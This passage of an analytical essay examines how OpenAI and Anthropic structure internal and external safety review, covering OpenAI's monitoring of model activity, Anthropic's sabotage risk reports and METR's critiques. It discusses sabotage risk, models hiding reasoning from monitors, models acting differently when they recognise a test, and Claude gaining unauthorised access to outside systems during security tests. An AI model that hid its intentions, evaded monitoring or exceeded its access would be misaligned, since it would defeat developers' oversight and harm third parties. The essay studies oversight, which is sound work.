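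Some risks now arise before there is a launch to review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI then built a system that inspects a model's internal activity as it works and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Safety, security and research staff are expected to pause the activity if a likely breach of a critical security boundary cannot be ruled out within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A compliance department could demand such a system, but researchers and engineers have to build it, and a research leader has to give up the computing power.

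OpenAI also has some evidence that integrated teams will slow down. By 18 August, weeks after the reorganisation, it had paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this type was still on hold. In September it cancelled its planned October release. Separate teams had not always done better. Fortune reported that the Superalignment team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, so having its own name and leaders did not give that team much influence.

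The August pause followed a public break-in, though, not an internal reviewer's objection. It shows that the new structure can respond to an accident that everybody has seen, but a second line exists mainly for earlier warnings, which are easier to doubt.

### The independence objection

Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, and reports to the executive in charge of research. aidatumpoint argues in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that this reporting line matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. When a safety researcher and a training team disagree, their shared boss can settle the matter before the SAG or the board hears of it. That boss may decide fairly, but will also be under pressure to keep to a schedule.

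Suppose instead that the flaw in the earlier example takes 60 days to fix no matter when someone finds it, because the company has to rebuild the model's training environment. Even if the embedded researcher reports it in the second week, the managers will refuse to fix it, since they accept only ten days. The fix then requires someone who is not responsible for the release date and can take the matter to the managers' superiors. Embedding safety staff therefore works better for the many flaws that are quick to fix than for the few that would disrupt the company's plans.

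Dividing the work by subject can also lead reviewers to misjudge risks that depend on more than one subject. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model that was good at hacking and could work for long periods without direction might get past the company's monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks. The person responsible for biological risks could run excellent tests and still be wrong about the overall danger, because the effectiveness of the model's safeguards depends on how well it can hack. Somebody has to combine these findings, which was part of the Preparedness team's job when it wrote the monthly report.

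OpenAI's handling of its upcoming model Astra shows why a separate reader of the rules would be useful. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have such ability. It paused many Astra workloads, let others continue under its strictest controls, and announced that it would revise the framework. This may have complied with the rule, because the evidence was preliminary and OpenAI had by then introduced stricter controls. But OpenAI did not explain whether those controls met the critical standard. A lawyer with no research background could have asked for that explanation in writing, and would have been in a better position to insist on it than a safety researcher whose manager wanted the training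 to continue.

A vice president of research and safety could not be the separate risk executive that the EU's Code of Practice describes, although OpenAI could give that role to someone else. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices match the Code and a Californian AI law, and named the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices. The reorganisation followed about six weeks later.

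OpenAI could answer much of this objection and keep most of the benefits of integration by leaving the specialists in the research teams and having a few experienced researchers outside those teams check their conclusions. The board's safety committee would decide these reviewers' pay and promotion. The SAG could do this work, but under the 2023 framework leadership appointed its members, so a member who wanted to be reappointed for another year would have had a reason not to displease the people whose decisions the group reviewed.

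### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes him as having led transparency work on the safety team. That work included the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026).

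Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Robinson's main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI succeeds by looking for problems and then improving its protections, but this trial-and-error approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson wanted AI developers to take the kind of care that nuclear plants do. OpenAI responded that it continued to strengthen its safety practices.

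Trial and error has advantages, because nobody can predict everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a model, and a company that waits for certainty will learn very little. Trial and error worked tolerably well for a flattering chatbot, but Robinson's argument is stronger for agents that can break into other companies' computers.

Robinson's criticism applies whether safety work is done by embedded researchers or independent reviewers, since both will have too little time if the pace of launches is the problem. Robinson led the reports on a dozen launches and so was well placed to see that pace, but perhaps less so to judge the research decisions behind each model. The essay is one person's account, and others who worked on the same launches may remember them differently.

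Bot Mutiny mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. No link to Robinson's resignation has emerged. The company may have had good reason to dismiss them, but colleagues who did not know the details could have become more cautious about sharing doubts.

### What the job market pays

The $555,000 salary for the head of Preparedness was very high for a risk reviewer. It was about seven times the median pay for US compliance officers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at about $78,000 in May 2024. The comparison is rough, since most compliance officers are not executives and do not work in technology. But it suggests that OpenAI set the salary to attract researchers, and knew it could not fill the post from an ordinary risk department.

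The salary was less impressive compared with what researchers could earn. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, nearly three times the advertised salary. The new head would also receive shares, but the advertisement did not give their value, so the total could have been well above or below a senior researcher's pay. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's chief technology officer disputed how common such offers were.

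Developers also had trouble keeping the people they hired. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that about 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. These figures are not specific to safety reviewers, but a head of Preparedness recruits from the same workforce.

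OpenAI could attract better reviewers by paying them as much as researchers. Banks must keep reviewers' pay separate from the results of the work they check. That would be harder at OpenAI, where much of everyone's pay is in shares, whose value may rise with each successful launch. A reviewer with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 if a delayed launch cut the share price by 5%. Paying that reviewer entirely in cash would remove the conflict of interest but might make the job less attractive than research.

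### What the moves cannot show about motives

There is little evidence that money or prestige draws safety leaders into research. Nobody has published what Madry, Candela or Scandinaro earned before and after their moves. People who change teams within a company often keep the same pay and shares, so the pay gap between risk staff and researchers may not have influenced these moves.

Madry's move has at least four plausible explanations. OpenAI may have needed a very good researcher to work on reasoning, which became central to its next models. Its leaders may have found Madry's reviews inconvenient. Madry may have preferred research to management, or the company may have wanted to combine its safety teams. Candela said he wanted to build things again, which is believable because many managers feel that way, but it does not explain why OpenAI went ten months without permanently filling the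 post.

Fortune (2026) also lists departures outside safety between April and August, including OpenAI's heads of video, science and enterprise sales. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that Brockman told CNBC such exits were not unusual and that OpenAI's attracted more scrutiny than other companies'. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a general change of executives before a planned stock market listing. If OpenAI's managers typically changed jobs once a year, we would expect about two moves in the 23 months when Preparedness had a head, only slightly fewer than the three that occurred.

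High turnover everywhere would make a deliberate weakening of the team less likely, but it would not improve the reviews. Each new head would still have to learn how the company's tests go wrong and earn enough respect to be listened to. Comparing the dates of the moves with the dates of the team's objections would tell us more about motives. If heads tended to move shortly after opposing a launch, deliberate weakening would be more likely, and if they moved at quiet times, Brockman's explanation would be more plausible. OpenAI does not appear to have published a record of when the Preparedness team or the SAG recommended against a release, or of how leadership responded.

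## Anthropic's use of researchers to review researchers

Anthropic had relied on researchers to review its models for several years before OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive in 2026. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires approval from the chief executive and from a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that has been held by co-founders with senior technical jobs. Most of the people who check the evidence for them are also researchers. These reviewers can follow an argument about a capability evaluation without help, but they work alongside the people who wrote it.

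### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The officer also interprets unclear rules, proposes changes to them and receives staff reports of possible breaches.

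The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together. Either could presumably block a release, but the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them.

Sam McCandlish served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer while he was chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when the company published *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). According to Anthropic, McCandlish later became chief architect and continued to lead pretraining, the largest stage of a model's training.

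A co-founder who is also chief science officer has the knowledge and standing that NASA's safety staff lacked before the Columbia accident. But he may have helped plan the research whose risks he is approving. To follow the arrangement in the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic would also need a risk executive who does not run research.

### What the 2026 policy changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Company experts draft the report, and other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The reviewers' comments go with the report to the chief executive and the officer.

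After the two approve a report, they must share it and the staff comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. Directors should therefore see the kind of objections that may never have reached Credit Suisse's senior risk managers, though normally only after the decision. The board and the Trust must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors creating similar risks anyway.

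Anthropic says that the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and that the directors the Trust appointed now form a majority of the board. Vas Narasimhan's appointment created this majority. He has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a regulated industry tests its products, but he would probably still need a researcher to explain why a capability evaluation had gone wrong. Since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

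The company also changed how staff can complain. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a process for anonymously notifying the officer of possible breaches. Staff can now choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on all complaints, substantiated or not. Anthropic also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might break the policy, which may suit a researcher who has doubts but does not want to accuse a colleague.

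In July, Anthropic reduced the number of potential critics of its complete Risk Report. It had promised to show the report to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### The pilot sabotage report

The best-documented review began before these changes. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a trial version of the kind of safety argument it expected to need for more capable models. The report assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model would act against its developers' intentions in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It mainly covered Claude Opus 4, released that May.

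The report argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide what it was doing during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then examined nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster, such as a model tampering with safety research, and concluded that the risk was very low but "not completely negligible".

Bowman (2025), the lead author, wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people. Much of it was asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. A risk officer could ask all of these questions. The work also revealed that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the nine scenarios. An IT auditor might have found the problem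 but would have needed a researcher to explain why it mattered.

Opus 4 had been public for months, so the reviewers could not have delayed its launch. That probably made it easier for everyone to be frank.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Both belonged to the Alignment Stress-Testing team, a group of researchers whose job includes looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety arguments. They could read everything Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as evidence that was never in the report. Bowman said the team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results.

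The team disagreed with some of the report's framing and doubted parts of its argument and evidence, but agreed that the risk was very low. The team's review and one by METR, the outside reviewer, led to several revisions of the report and a substantial revision of the list of ways a model could cause harm.

Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They published the report alongside both reviews instead of waiting for everyone to agree. This let readers see that specialists with the same evidence had disagreed, which a summary written after a compromise would have hidden.

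### METR's outside review

METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says METR's staff could see the complete report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and internal evidence about the model's abilities. They could also ask Anthropic's staff questions.

METR began by giving Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One concerned the reasoning a model writes before answering. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but it is weaker evidence if training has discouraged the model from writing them down. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

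Anthropic acknowledged that "internal miscommunications" on the subject came to light only because of METR's questions. It revised parts of the report and said that working with METR had sped up changes to how it trained newer models. Anthropic's own reviewers had the necessary expertise and at least as much access as METR, but they apparently didn't catch the mistake until METR asked for a written answer and then asked what it was based on. Writing that checklist took research experience, but asking the follow-up question did not.

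METR's draft review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and its final version listed three and nine. The drop overstates the agreement a little, because Anthropic settled some points in conversation and METR added new ones. METR still thought the report was too confident that the model would show visible signs of bad intentions and would behave the same way when it recognised a test. It also wanted Anthropic to explain more clearly how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

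METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview is a weak check on a large company, but the method was sensible and would need only more volunteers to work better.

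### Whether the practice continued in 2026

Anthropic repeated the process for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic says it gave the Stress-Testing team the text it had removed from its public sabotage report. METR (2026) saw five of the removed passages and the team's draft review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The Stress-Testing team also had access to the text removed from the later report on Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

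METR was more critical of the first Risk Report under the new policy. It reviewed the section in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's models had become too good for most of the company's tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

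METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.
- The title and wording told staff that the survey would help rule out a higher level of risk.
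- Five people did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers had been reassuring.
- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

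Finding these faults doesn't require knowing how to train an AI model. A pollster would have noticed most of them, and a compliance officer could have found the missing answer by comparing the published sentence with the 16 responses. Anthropic had an internal review of the report, which it shared with METR, but the miscount was still in the published version in late April. Researchers may be less careful with a staff survey than with an experiment because surveys are not their usual kind of evidence.

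Other objections did require expertise. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It also doubted that staff could judge how much AI affected their work, because its own trials had shown that software developers often get this wrong.

METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests and Opus 4.6's months of public use. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

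Future outside reviews remain partly voluntary. The policy requires one only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to receive their comments before the board sees the report, but does not yet require this.

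### Competence, incentives and influence

Anthropic's arrangement provides competent reviewers for questions about models. But the survey shows that research skill does not carry over to every kind of evidence, and a failure disclosed in August 2026 shows that it does not cover every kind of control. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody received a warning. An ordinary IT auditor could have caught this by comparing a list of everyone who could reach the model with a list of the traffic the filters covered.

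Internal reviewers' incentives to challenge the work are weaker. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers and their managers from having a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic evidently believes that financial interests and personal ties can affect a reviewer's judgment, but its internal reviewers work there and many of them probably own shares. They may also later need a reference or a place on a project from someone whose work they criticised.

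Shared assumptions may be harder to deal with, because they can mislead even an honest reviewer. The pilot report relied partly on exercises in which researchers planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. METR thought the report made too much of the teams' success, since the planted faults were broad and easy to trigger. Bowman and Hubinger both co-wrote the 2025 paper on one of these exercises with Samuel Marks and others. Hubinger therefore knew the method's limits better than most people, but he was reviewing a report that cited his own work as evidence.

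The reviewers' influence is hard to measure. The pilot reviews changed the text and sped up a change in training, which is better evidence of influence than many companies could offer. But METR agreed with the overall conclusion in both the pilot and the February review, so neither shows what would happen if a reviewer considered a model too dangerous to release. Neither the Stress-Testing team nor METR has a veto under the policy. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's February review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

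### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Anthropic argues that experts need this much discretion because fixed rules go out of date. It stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The 2026 rewrite loosened the policy further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now says it cannot promise this alone, because if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

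Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Even if Anthropic is right about its competitors, the change weakens any reviewer who lacks research expertise. A compliance officer can check whether the company ran the tests and installed the safeguards on a list. Under the new policy, the standards for the most capable models mostly call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and only someone who understands the research can tell a strong argument from a weak one. Anthropic concedes in the policy that people may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment.

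Anthropic can reply that it now publishes its arguments, so outside experts can judge them. This has had some success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admitted having wrongly doubted the value of these reports, because the August one disclosed alarming problems that the company could have kept quiet. That praise assumes Anthropic did not leave out anything worse. METR also cautioned that the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was not designed to provide "robust accountability", even though it did not give companies the right to approve the report.

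### When AI does part of the research

These arrangements assume that researchers know the work because they do it, which is becoming less true. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a reviewer would want people to check a sample of the ratings. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and internal systems, and that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

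OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday means that agents did about three-quarters of the total work time. Anthropic instead estimated who led the work, and an agent can spend days on an experiment that a person designed. OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show that it had automated three times as much research as Anthropic.

In the invented break-in test, the experienced tester found the problem by reading the failed attempts. If a model runs the test, reads the failures and writes the summary, the research lead may know little more about them than a risk officer who reads the same summary. Their gap in expertise would shrink, but only because the research lead had learned less. Senior researchers could still draw on years of earlier experience, but people who joined in 2026 may never build up that experience.

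Anthropic anticipates part of this problem in its policy. It warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. AI systems can also miss evidence. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic later reported that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. A reviewer with no research background could have asked for a list of every security test and checked it against the list of those searched.

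AI may also help such reviewers. A risk officer could have a model sort a test's failed attempts into refusals, crashes and genuine failures, then read a few of each. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people checking summaries found more flaws when a model suggested possible ones. But those people could compare each suggestion with the original text, while a compliance officer who asks a model what is wrong with a capability evaluation might receive ten plausible criticisms and be unable to tell which ones matter. If the officer uses Claude to review a report on Claude, the reviewer and the subject may also share blind spots. A competitor's model might avoid this, but Anthropic would have to trust the competitor with confidential test results.

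No developer appears to have published a test of whether AI tools help risk staff find flaws in safety evaluations. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. A company could take 20 old evaluation reports, plant an error in half, and count how many errors its risk staff found with and without a model's help. It would also need to count how often the staff objected to the sound reports.
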